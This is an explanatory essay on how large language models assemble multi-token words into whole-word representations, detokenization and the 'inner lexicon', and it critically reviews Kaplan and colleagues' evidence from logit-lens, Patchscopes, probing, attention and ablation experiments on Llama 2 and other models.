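# Guy Kaplan's account of how language models assemble words from tokens: attention gathers, feed-forward layers retrieve

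## What does the paper say happens when a word arrives in pieces?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Before the model processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Common English words usually have their own tokens, but rarer words are split into several, and the cuts can fall where a reader wouldn't put them. For example, "unhappiness" may become "un", "h" and "appiness". Models still recover the meaning of such words well.

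*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model combines the pieces of a word into an internal representation of the whole word in two steps. First, attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, carries the earlier pieces to the word's last token. Then feed-forward layers, which transform each token's representation separately, retrieve a stored representation of the whole word and add it to that last token's representation. The paper calls this process detokenization, and the set of words a model can represent this way its inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, call this the most comprehensive account to date, but dispute that the second step is retrieval.

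### How words get split

Most current models split text using byte-pair encoding, a method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted from data compression. The algorithm starts from single characters. It counts every adjacent pair of symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats for as many rounds as the designer chooses. Frequent words end up as single symbols, while rare ones stay in parts. In a small demonstration with the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", four merges produce "low" and a word-final "er". The tokenizer can then write "lower", which was not among those words, as "low" plus "er".

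That split happens to match the parts of the word, but the algorithm goes only by frequency. Sennrich and colleagues hoped that a translation network would work out unfamiliar words from familiar parts, as a German speaker can with "Sonnensystem" (solar system), but they noted that some of their splits do not allow this. In "unhappiness", for example, "un" is informative, but "h" and "appiness" mean nothing separately. Even a missing space can change the split. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Harvard", which is a single token after a space but splits into "Har" and "vard" without one. Adding up the meanings of the parts will not get a model far with words like these, so it has to register the combination somehow.

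### Why the last token matters

The model begins by looking up each token in its input embedding matrix, a table with one vector for every vocabulary entry. In Llama 2-7B, the model at the centre of the paper's experiments, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Every layer holds an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two additions at one token position roughly as follows:

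middle state = state before the layer + attention update

state after the layer = middle state + feed-forward update

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at a token's position after a given layer is that token's hidden state. After the final layer, the output embedding matrix converts the hidden state into a score for each vocabulary entry as a candidate for the next token.

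An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. At a given position, each head assigns a weight to every position it can read from, takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from the hidden states there, and adds the result to the current position's stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes moving information as the fundamental action of these heads. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, so it cannot combine "un" with "appiness" unless attention has already moved information from "un" to the position of "appiness".

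An attention head in these models can read only from its own position and earlier ones. The hidden state at "un" is therefore the same whatever comes next, and the state at "h" can reflect only the first two pieces of "unhappiness". The last token, "appiness", is the first position with access to all three pieces, so it is the earliest place where a single vector for the whole word could form. Kaplan and colleagues report that they can usually decode the whole word from the hidden state there.

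### The feed-forward layer as a memory

The idea that a feed-forward layer could "retrieve" anything comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, they write the layer as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, K and V are matrices that the model learned in training, and f is a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each row of K is a key, kᵢ, and the matching row of V is its value, vᵢ. Written out row by row, the formula becomes

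FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …, where mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ)

The product x·kᵢ measures how well the input matches a key. The resulting coefficient mᵢ sets how much of the corresponding value goes into the output.

A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers. The first records how strongly attention has delivered the earlier pieces of a word, and the second records the last token itself. After attention has done its work, x = (2, 1). The layer has three key-value pairs:

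| Key responds to | Key | Match x·k | Coefficient | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| earlier pieces | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 6) |
| last token | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| last token without earlier pieces | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (5, −2) | (0, 0) |

The output is the sum of the contributions, (1, 7). That vector isn't in any row of the table, but it points in almost the same direction as (0, 3). Adding it to the residual stream gives (3, 8), so the hidden state, which pointed mostly along the first axis, now points mostly along the second.

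If attention had delivered nothing, x would have been (0, 1), the coefficients 0, 1 and 1, and the output (6, −1), which is quite different even though the last token is the same. This is why attention has to gather information before the feed-forward layer acts. With a weaker signal from attention, x = (1, 1), the output is (1, 4). The output changes gradually with the input, and the layer never selects and returns a single entry as a dictionary would.

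Every feed-forward layer of this shape equals such a sum, so the formula alone does not show that the layer stores anything recognisable. To find out whether it does, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer, sampled 160 keys, and collected the training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then searched the passages for patterns and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, often a shared final word, so these keys are roughly the kind of detector that word recognition would need.

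The values in those lower layers were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues checked whether a value's top-ranked vocabulary item matched the token that followed the key's strongest trigger passage. Agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to only 3.5% in the layers above, though that is far more than chance. Since detokenization is supposed to happen in early and middle layers, the original evidence that feed-forward layers act as memories is stronger for the keys in those layers than for the values. But the test compared values with the next token, and a stored word vector would represent the current word, so the low agreement is only weak evidence against the inner lexicon.

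The formula needs a small correction for Llama 2, because its feed-forward layers are gated. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) gives the modified version, in which each coefficient is the product of two match scores, one of which has passed through the non-linear function. Coefficients can then be negative, in which case the layer subtracts the corresponding value. The output is still a weighted sum of stored vectors, and researchers still interpret gated layers as memories, for example in *MemoryLLM* (2026).

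### "Unhappiness", step by step

In the paper's example, the tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", and the model looks up a vector for each. In the early layers, attention heads at "appiness" add information from the two preceding positions to the residual stream. The hidden state there still contains the embedding of "appiness", but now also carries some trace of the earlier pieces.

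Feed-forward layers then take this mixture as input. In Kaplan's account, the mixture matches keys whose values carry the representation of "unhappiness", and the layers write that representation into the residual stream. Further updates follow until the representation, in the paper's phrase, "takes over" the hidden state. The rest of the network can then process the last token much as it would a word with its own vocabulary entry. The same should hold for a word that experimenters split artificially. If they feed in "cats" as "ca" and "ts", the state at "ts" should come to resemble the model's usual state for "cats".

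Because layers can only add to the residual stream, "takes over" is a stronger claim than it may sound. The word vector may become larger than everything else in the sum, or some updates may cancel the old contents. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. The two-step hypothesis is compatible with either possibility.

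Kaplan and colleagues also describe the lexicon as "soft". Several vectors combine to represent a word, so "unhappiness" need not have a single stored vector, and a word may be stored and retrieved in more than one layer. This fits what Geva and colleagues had found about memories in general. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the key-value pairs in a layer, or hundreds at once. In at least about 68% of cases, the vocabulary item ranked highest by the layer's output was not ranked highest by any single value.

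The soft version, in which many memories contribute by degrees, is more plausible than a literal dictionary but harder to test. Deleting one key-value pair, or even a whole layer's contribution, need not remove the word. As far as I can tell, "retrieval" still means that training stored information about particular words in the feed-forward weights, and that the right combination of pieces brings it out. The alternative is a general procedure that builds a word's representation from whatever pieces arrive, though the line between the two is not sharp in the soft version.

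### Where the idea came from

The term "detokenization" predates the paper. Researchers at Anthropic suggested in 2022 that neurons in early layers serve largely to "de-tokenize" their input, turning raw tokens into more useful units. Gurnee and colleagues looked for these neurons a year later. (In the terms used above, a neuron is one key-value pair, and its activation is the coefficient.) They chose 21 compounds such as "social security", whose two words mean something different together than apart, and searched for neurons that activate when the words appear together but not when either appears without the other.

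Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that discriminated almost perfectly on the test data. On a much wider range of text, though, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated word sequences, so no single neuron could be the entry for "social security". But when they added up the activations of three such neurons from one layer, the total separated "social security" almost completely from every other combination they observed, because the unrelated sequences that activated each neuron were mostly different.

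A network has good reason to share neurons among token pairs. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million ordered pairs, while the largest model in that study, with 6.9 billion parameters, had about 524,000 neurons, far too few for one per pair. Sharing can work because only one pair can end at any given position, so two pairs never need the same neurons at the same moment. The result gives the "soft" lexicon a concrete mechanism, at least for recognising a combination, but doesn't show what vector the neurons then write.

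In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from models and swapped neighbouring ones. The models usually kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, but interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. From this and other measurements, they proposed that processing happens in four overlapping stages: detokenization, building features, assembling candidate predictions, and sharpening the choice among them. They also found that attention heads in early layers put more of their weight on the previous five tokens than later heads do, as they would need to do to gather the pieces of a word.

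Neither finding is specific to words. Deleting the first layer disrupts all later processing, and attention to nearby tokens would also help with phrases and grammar. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis, saying that the boundaries are fuzzy and that different kinds of token may follow different paths. Kaplan and colleagues took from this work the idea that detokenization happens in early layers. They narrowed the question to single words, where one can compare the hidden state at the last piece with a known target.

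## Can the whole word be read from the last token, and how far can the readouts be trusted?

If the two-step account is right, the hidden state at "appiness" should represent "unhappiness" at some layer, and a researcher with access to the model's internals should be able to read the word from it. Kaplan and colleagues tested this on Llama 2-7B with three readouts. One separates words from nonwords, one picks the best-matching vocabulary entry, and one gets the model to write the word out. All three gave positive results at the last token, but the word appeared at different depths depending on the readout, and the positive results need careful interpretation.

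### Words against shuffled nonwords

For the sorting test, Kaplan and colleagues drew 10,000 multi-token words from the Gutenberg corpus, a collection of books. A little over half were two tokens long, and most of the rest were three. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens while keeping each in a typical position, so that "ing" still came last. They recorded the hidden state at each item's last token at every layer, then classified a held-out fifth of the items using the four nearest labelled states.

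In the first few layers, the classifier did little better than chance. Its accuracy climbed between layers 2 and 6, reached 89% at layer 13 and fell slightly after layer 20. Its mistakes were understandable, since it labeled rare words such as "Unitarianism" as gibberish and labeled "nonwith" and "quadruropic" as words.

To check whether the hidden states merely reflect that certain tokens often occur together, the team repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens. The opening tokens of a word occur together at least as often as the whole word does, so a co-occurrence signal should appear there too, but accuracy was only 61%.

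That makes simple co-occurrence an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out memory of complete token sequences. Because "un" and "h" can begin many words, a model that had only memorized the sequence "un", "h", "appiness" would also give its clearest signal at the last token. The classifier also returns only a yes or no, so a state can get a yes without identifying any particular word.

### Naming the word with the logit lens

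To identify a word, Kaplan and colleagues needed a known vector to compare the hidden state with. Single-token words such as "cats" already have one in the input embedding matrix. The researchers took text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and split single-token words of more than three characters into two to five random pieces. They fed the model the 100 tokens that preceded the word, followed by the pieces.

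They then applied the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It scores each vocabulary entry w by how well its vector matches the hidden state h, and names the highest scorer:

score(w) = h · e_w

The vectors e_w usually come from the output matrix, and the readout is a guess at the next token. Kaplan's team wanted to read the current word, so they used the input embeddings instead. Ranking by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, gave almost the same curve.

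The hit rate began to rise after layer 4, was high from layer 8 and peaked above 80% near layer 15. For 93.2% of the words, the lens returned the original word in at least one layer. With about 32,000 entries in the vocabulary, chance would produce almost no hits. The rates were only slightly lower without the preceding text, so that text doesn't explain the result either.

Typos are a more telling test, because a hidden state that only recorded its input pieces would not be expected to yield the correct spelling. Deleting one character turns "development" into "develoment", which the tokenizer splits into "de", "vel" and "oment". The lens still decoded the correctly spelled word for about 40% of such items around layer 15, and for 66% in at least one layer. In these cases the model must have connected the pieces with a word it had already learned.

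The word can be present in the hidden state well before the lens names it. Suppose the vectors for "ts" and "cats" are perpendicular and have length 1, and the state at "ts" is

h = 3·e_ts + 2·e_cats

The score is 3 for "ts" and 2 for "cats", so the lens returns "ts". If the next layer adds another 2·e_cats, the score for "cats" rises to 4 and the lens returns "cats", even though e_cats was already in the sum. A hit therefore marks the layer where the word scores higher than everything else in the vocabulary.

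### What the lens misses

The logit lens is known to fail on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Furman and colleagues could not get plausible predictions from it on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. On one GPT-Neo model, its output was uninterpretable before layer 21. They proposed a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer.

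The logit lens can mislead because it treats every layer as if it used the same coordinates. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises the evidence against this assumption. The statistics of hidden states differ more when more layers separate them, and the readouts favour some tokens over others. In early layers the output can be close to noise. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the lens mostly produces uncommon tokens there, probably just because most tokens in the vocabulary are uncommon.

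A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, corrects for changes between layers by estimating how a small change in a hidden state would affect the model's output, averaged over a thousand prompts. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which introduced the lens, reports that its readouts are also noisy in roughly the first third of the network, where much of detokenization is supposed to happen. In its basic form, the lens can only be used to read out single tokens.

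These criticisms concern readouts through the output matrix, at the end of the network. Kaplan's version uses the input embeddings. The residual stream starts in the same coordinates as those embeddings, so the mismatch should be small at first and grow with depth. If so, it may account for some of the decline after layer 15. Kaplan and colleagues tentatively attribute the decline to the model shifting towards predicting the next token.

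Other information in the hidden state can also interfere with a readout. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing on hidden states from Llama 2-7B. The nearest neighbour was the right answer 47% of the time with raw states, and 80% after they used the weights of certain attention heads to isolate the words' meanings. Solving analogies is harder than naming a word, but the result shows how much a comparison of raw states can miss.

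So a miss is hard to interpret, but a hit is much stronger evidence, because mismatched coordinates would be very unlikely to produce the right word out of 32,000 four times in five. Even then, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the lens shows at most that information can be recovered from the state, and the model may not use it.

### Getting the model to repeat the word

The lens cannot return "unhappiness", however clearly the hidden state represents it, because the embedding matrix has no row for that word. It can only return some other entry.

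For multi-token words, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues published in 2024. Kaplan's group took the hidden state at the word's last token and inserted it into a new run of the same model, as the input vector at X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". They counted a hit if the model then wrote every token of the word, such as "un", "h" and "appiness" for "unhappiness". The model had to do this from a single vector, of a kind it had never received as input in training.

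The model repeated 64% of the words when given states from layers 5 to 7, and the rate declined in later layers. It repeated 77.4% of the words from at least one layer.

Unlike the lens, Patchscopes doesn't require the hidden state to resemble an existing embedding. It also sends a half-finished representation from layer 5 through all 32 layers again, which may complete it. But the model has to handle a mid-network vector as input and then spell the word correctly.

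### When does the word arrive?

| Readout | Items | What counts as a hit | Rate rises | Peak | In at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | multi-token words and nonwords | the state lies among states of the right class | layers 2–6 | 89%, layer 13 | – |
| Logit lens | artificially split words | the word's own embedding scores highest | after layer 4 | over 80%, near layer 15 | 93.2% |
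| Logit lens | words with typos | the correct word's embedding scores highest | after layer 4 | about 40%, near layer 15 | 66% |
| Patchscopes | multi-token words | the model writes out all the tokens | around layers 3–4 | 64%, layers 5–7 | 77.4% |

The paper's introduction gives a simpler picture. It states that the last token can in most cases be decoded as the full word after 3 to 5 layers, for single-token and multi-token words alike, with some words needing up to 15. This roughly fits the Patchscopes curve. It fits the logit-lens curve poorly, since that one has barely begun to rise by layer 5 and peaks about ten layers later. (The paper also varies on the peaks themselves. A caption puts them at layers 16–17 for the lens and 5 for Patchscopes, where the text has 15 and 7.)

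Some of the gap may be real, because the two readouts were run on different kinds of words. A natural multi-token word is usually split into the same tokens each time, while the model has rarely encountered "ca" followed by "ts". But the two readouts also have different criteria for success. Running Patchscopes on the artificially split words would help to separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such run. Activation patching, which copies hidden states between runs, places most of the word assembly even earlier, by layer 2 for two-token words, according to Busigin and Pinter. Each successful readout shows that the information is present by that layer, but it may have arrived earlier.

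### Repeating a word is not the same as having it stored

If the model repeats a word, Kaplan and colleagues treat that word as part of its inner lexicon. But the model could also repeat a word without combining its pieces into a unit. By hypothesis, attention has already brought the earlier pieces to the last token, and the hidden state there might hold them as a list, "un, then h, then appiness", which the model could write out again.

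The paper reports no Patchscopes run on nonwords, the obvious control, although the team already had thousands of them from the sorting test. If the model repeated "nonwith" about as readily as "unhappiness", the 64% would show good memory for short token sequences and little about a lexicon. The case for stored words would be much stronger if the model mostly failed to repeat nonwords. The typo results suggest that the model recognises words, but they come from the logit lens and from words that have their own vocabulary entries.

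Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, raise a similar problem for Patchscopes in general. They tested Llama 3.1-8B on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes averaged 38% when reading one hidden state, while the same model averaged 64% when answering from the plain text. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the input text from the hidden state, and had a model answer from the reconstruction. This method matched Patchscopes on three of the six question types and partly matched it on the others.

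A single hidden state can therefore hold enough of the input for a reading model to work from it alone. For the inner lexicon, the input is the word's list of tokens. Li's other main finding, that a reading model may fill in facts from its own knowledge, matters less here because Kaplan's team used the same model to produce and read the hidden states.

In *Defragmenting Language Models* (April 2026), Mehta, Subramani and colleagues applied Patchscopes to every run of tokens inside a word as well as to the whole word. Their main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives "Layla" as "L", "ay" and "la". They could read "Lay" from the state at "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" from the state at "la" in the fifth. They saw this step-by-step merging of prefixes in several languages, including English and Gujarati, and call it subword detokenization.

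They conclude that the lexicon is compositional rather than a strict division between words and non-words, with fragments serving as intermediate units in building the full word. This would explain how a model handles long words split into many pieces, and it fits the "soft" lexicon that Kaplan's team proposed.

But we would also expect this result if Patchscopes detects remembered token sequences. After one layer, the state at "ay" could produce "Lay" while containing little more than "ay" and a trace of the "L" before it. The example is also awkward because "Lay" is itself an English word. A better test would compare common fragments with equally long ones that are rare in the training data. The readout should work much better on the common fragments if the model stores them as units, but should work on both if the model has a general ability to hold a few tokens in order.

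### The pieces fade

Some evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover particular information from hidden states. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2-7B to identify the token at a given position and its neighbours. They used a separate probe for each layer and each distance, up to three tokens back. They expected the last token of a name like "Star Wars" to keep a record of the tokens before it.

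Feucht and colleagues instead found that at the last tokens of names, and of multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles, the probes rapidly became less accurate at identifying the earlier tokens and even the current one. Accuracy did not drop this way at other tokens. They place the drop around layer 10 and suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens as it forms a representation of the whole name or word.

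This is close to what "takes over" should look like. The probes can't show whether the model cancels the old contents or only obscures them, and the contents could survive in a form that a linear probe doesn't detect. The effect is also a weak marker of individual words. When Feucht and colleagues turned it into a score and searched the Wikipedia text for sequences with strong erasure, they recovered about 1,800 from Llama 2-7B. About 45% of these were multi-token words or names, but the search found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3-8B, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names.

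Comparing the erasure results with the Patchscopes curve gives some support to both explanations. If the model were only repeating a list of pieces, retrieval should be best in the earliest layers after attention has delivered them, but it keeps improving until layers 5 to 7. That favours the explanation that the pieces form a unit over time. Retrieval then falls as the pieces fade, as the list explanation predicts. The experiments used different words, so the timing can't settle the question.

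The last token also matters in image generators, whose text encoders turn a prompt into vectors. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) generated images from one token's vector at a time. They found that an item's meaning is typically in its last token's vector when the encoder processes text only from left to right. The position varies in T5, which processes text in both directions.

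### Using the vectors as vocabulary entries

If a hidden state really stands for a word, it should also work in ordinary text, outside a prompt that asks for repetition. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by adding multi-token words to Llama 2-7B's vocabulary. For each word they took the state r from the earliest layer at which Patchscopes succeeded. They mapped it into the space of the input embeddings, using a distance-preserving transformation T that they had fitted on existing tokens only, and then refined the result:

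ê = T·r

new entry = ê + W·ê

They made the output entry the same way. They briefly trained the refinement matrices W, which all new words share, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

On WikiText, the expanded model's top guess for the next token was right 51.9% of the time, against 52.2% for the original model. Making the new entries by averaging the embeddings of a word's pieces instead lowered accuracy to 47.3%. The gap was larger in Arabic, where accuracy was 53.2% with the hidden-state entries, 53.5% for the original model and 21.1% with the averaged entries. The new entries also shortened the input by 10.5% on WikiText and 14.5% in Arabic.

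Overall accuracy partly hides the drop in accuracy on new words, because most tokens in the text were not new words. When the next word in WikiText was a new one, the original model predicted its first piece 32.2% of the time. The expanded model predicted either that piece or the new single token 28.4% of the time.

Still, the model can evidently use these vectors, which partly answers the objection that a readout shows only that information is recoverable. It doesn't show that each vector is a stored word. A compact record of "un, h, appiness" in order could also stand in for the word in running text. The vectors do better than an average of the pieces, but this proves only that they contain more than an unordered mixture.

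The advantage over averaging also depends on the language. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, Mehta and colleagues found that entries from hidden states did better than averaging for most languages in non-Latin scripts, by about 20 points in several, but averaging did best for languages in the Latin alphabet. They trained the new embeddings after initializing them, so their results aren't directly comparable with Kaplan's. Still, Kaplan's result for English text may not carry over to other models and training methods.

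Only words that passed Patchscopes could enter the vocabulary. The pass rate was 72.9% on WikiText, 58.3% on biomedical abstracts, and only 16% in Arabic. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that many Arabic words are not in the model's lexicon. They offer the same explanation for the 22.6% of words that were never recovered in the main experiment.

That may be right, since Llama 2 has probably seen far less Arabic than English. But a word can also fail because the prompt doesn't suit it, or because the model recognises it and then misspells it, which is more likely in scripts that tokenizers cut into many small pieces. Mehta and colleagues found that the savings from new entries grew with model size across four sizes of Qwen3.5, except at 4 billion parameters. They suspect that the 4-billion-parameter model tended to start writing out its "thinking" when it should have repeated the word, which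 would have nothing to do with its vocabulary. Showing that a word is missing would require testing whether the model can use its meaning, for instance by asking for a definition or a translation.

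## What shows that attention gathers the pieces and feed-forward layers supply the word?

The readouts show that a whole word becomes recoverable at its last token, but not which parts of the network put it there. Kaplan and colleagues measure attention weights to support the claim that attention gathers the pieces. To support the claim that feed-forward layers supply the word, they read those layers' outputs directly and then run ablations, which remove a component's output to see what fails without it. Their evidence for attention is weaker because it includes no intervention, but other researchers supplied one in March 2026.

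### How much the last token attends to the earlier piece

Kaplan and colleagues ran the 5,571 two-token words in 1,000 WikiText documents, in context, through Llama 2-7B. In each layer, they measured the average attention weight that a word's second token gives to its first. As a control, they measured the weight that single-token words give to the token just before them. The distance is one position in both cases, so a general preference for nearby tokens can't explain any difference between them.

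In layers 1 and 2, counting from 0, the two-token words attended far more to the preceding token than the single-token words did. Their attention to it then fell by up to about 90%, and the single-token words attended more from layer 3 to layer 17. Words of three and four tokens followed a similar pattern. We would expect roughly this timing if the last token first collects the earlier pieces and the feed-forward layers then work on the result.

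The pattern is less consistent at the ends of the network. In layer 0, single-token words attended more. Two-token words attended more again in layers 18, 21, 25, 27, 29 and 30, and in the last layer the difference was not significant. Kaplan's team suggests that by then the model is combining predictions and attention matters less, but the attention data alone can't confirm this.

The drop after layer 2 is also harder to interpret than the peak. Kaplan and colleagues take it to mean that the model largely ignores the pieces once it has gathered them. But the token before a single-token word usually belongs to the previous word, which later layers may use for grammar and meaning. From the second token of a two-token word, the previous word is two positions back. A model that attended equally to the previous word in both cases would therefore attend less to the immediately preceding token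 when that token is a fragment of the same word. Measuring attention to the previous word as well as to the previous token would help distinguish these explanations.

The early peak may have its own confound, token frequency. The token before a single-token word is often very common, such as "the", while the first piece of a rare word tends to be less common, and some attention heads give uncommon tokens a bonus whatever the context. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found this in the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2, a 12-layer model. In one head, the rank correlation between a token's frequency and its bonus was −0.68. If Llama 2 has similar heads, some of the extra attention in layers 1 and 2 may reflect how rare the first piece is. Matching the two groups for token frequency would settle this.

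### A preference written into the weights

Kamoda and colleagues did most of their analysis without running any text through the model. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying their hidden states through a learned matrix W. In GPT-2's first layer, each hidden state is just the token's vector e plus a vector p for its position, apart from scaling, so the score for token i attending to an earlier token j can be expanded:

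(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = eᵢWeⱼᵀ + pᵢWpⱼᵀ + two mixed terms

Two further terms depend only on the earlier token or its position, and the bonus for rare tokens is one of them.

The term eᵢWeⱼᵀ measures the affinity between two tokens regardless of their positions. When the current token is "iens", head 7's highest affinity among all 50,257 vocabulary entries is for "sap" and its second highest is for "Al", which would form "sapiens" and "Aliens". The researchers also tested how well affinity identifies the tokens that most often precede a given token in web text. Head 7 averaged 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The position terms add a preference for nearby tokens, which the researchers confirmed for this head on real text.

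Gathering the pieces of a word requires both preferences, so finding them in the weights of a single head is useful. But the same head has a high affinity from "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so it favours frequent pairs in general. Kamoda and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't explain how the model switches this mechanism off for single-token words, which need no assembly. The first layer may also matter less in larger versions of GPT-2. When Busigin and Pinter copied the last token's whole hidden state after layer 1 from a well-assembled word into a badly assembled one in GPT-2 Large and XL, this closed only 2.3% of the gap between them.

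### What the weights leave out

Even a perfectly controlled comparison of attention weights would show only where information could come from. The update also depends on the vectors that the head adds up, known as value vectors:

update = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + …

The weights α add up to 1, but the value vectors can differ greatly in length and direction. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the first piece of a word, whose value vector is (0.1, 0), and 0.1 to an earlier word, whose value vector is (0, 3). Their contributions are (0.09, 0) and (0, 0.3), so the first piece contributes less than a third as much as the earlier word despite getting nine times the weight.

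Something like this happens in real models, which often give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text. Kamoda and colleagues cite a measurement in GPT-2-medium where that token's value vector was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. In split words, the content of the transfer also matters more than the pattern. When Busigin and Pinter copied parts of layer 1's attention between two words in Llama 2-7B, the value vectors carried almost the whole effect, and copying the attention patterns changed almost nothing. (The patterns may still be necessary. If both words already attend to their first piece in much the same way, swapping the patterns would have no effect.)

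### Blocking attention inside a word

A more direct test is to stop the transfer and see whether the word still forms. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, using models that received their input one character at a time, so that "France" arrived as six tokens. On four sets of questions, this input lowered accuracy by between 2 and 9 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and by more than 30 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, compared with ordinary input.

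To measure word recovery, the researchers applied the logit lens with input embeddings, as Kaplan's team had. They counted an ordinary token as recovered if it was among the lens's five best matches at any character position. The best layer's score ranged from 51% to 97%, depending on the model and the questions. This criterion is lenient, but the scores were only slightly lower when they checked for each token just at the positions of its own characters.

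They then blocked attention among characters that belong to the same ordinary token. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered word recovery in all three models. Blocking it from an early layer through the last also substantially reduced accuracy on the questions, while starting in a later layer did much less harm. These results support the claim that early attention inside a word helps to form the word, and attention weights can't provide this kind of evidence.

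However, the paper describes the mask inconsistently. In the text, the mask stops characters from attending to "one another", but the formula sets the attention score to minus infinity for every pair of positions in the word, including each character paired with itself. Suppose a head at the "c" in "France" normally gives 0.5 of its weight to the "c", 0.3 to the earlier letters and 0.2 to earlier words. Since the weights must add up to 1, blocking only the earlier letters would raise the share of earlier words to about 0.29. Blocking the "c" as well would raise it to 1.

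If the code follows the formula, each head at these positions therefore brings in a lot of unrelated material. The "c" itself would remain, because attention only adds to the residual stream, but the additions could obscure it. This might cause some of the drop in recovery, and a run that blocked only each character's attention to itself would show how much.

Yang and colleagues address the worry about general damage with one example. They asked for the capital of France and blocked attention only within "France". The probability of "Paris" as the next token fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, and "Rome", "Berlin" and "Madrid" were the next most probable. The model evidently still processed the question as one about a capital but could no longer identify the country. But the mask left the rest of the question alone, so the same thing would happen if unrelated material had swamped the letters of "France".

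If attention has to gather the characters, longer tokens should also be harder to recover. In Qwen, recovery fell from 86% for two-character tokens to 39% for those with five or more characters. It fell less in Llama. In Gemma, recovery was 83% for two characters, 90% for three, 91% for four and 82% for five or more, so the number of characters can't be the only obstacle.

### Removing the word's direction

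Yang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the recovered word, which a readout alone can't show. They took the word's vector w from the output embedding matrix and subtracted its component from the hidden state h at each of the word's characters:

h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩w

Here ⟨h, w⟩ measures how far h points in the direction of w. The researchers repeated the subtraction in every layer from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in the early layers where words first became recoverable, and hardly at all when they started late. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, yet removing their directions from there onwards still lowered accuracy a lot.

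This suggests that the model needs the word early on and can do without it later. But starting early also means intervening in more layers, and the researchers describe no control that removes a random direction from the same layers. The printed formula removes the component exactly only if w has length 1. If w had length 2, the formula would leave a component three times as large, pointing the opposite way. Qwen2.5-7B also has separate input and output embeddings. The recovery score uses the input vectors and the intervention uses the output vectors, so the intervention removes a different direction from the one the researchers detected.

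None of this shows which component writes the word into the hidden state. Attention might deliver the word's vector directly, with the feed-forward layers adding little, so the claim that those layers retrieve the word needs separate evidence.

### Reading the feed-forward outputs

For this, Kaplan and colleagues returned to the words with typos. They applied the logit lens to the vector that each feed-forward layer adds, rather than to the accumulated hidden state. The correct word appeared in these updates a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state. On their project page, Kaplan and colleagues report that updates match the word in roughly 5% of layers. For 70% of words, at least one update matched, compared with 66% for the hidden state. (The paper's introduction says 85% for what seems to be the same measurement.)

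Chance can't explain these matches, since one random guess in each of the 32 layers would be right for only about 0.1% of words.

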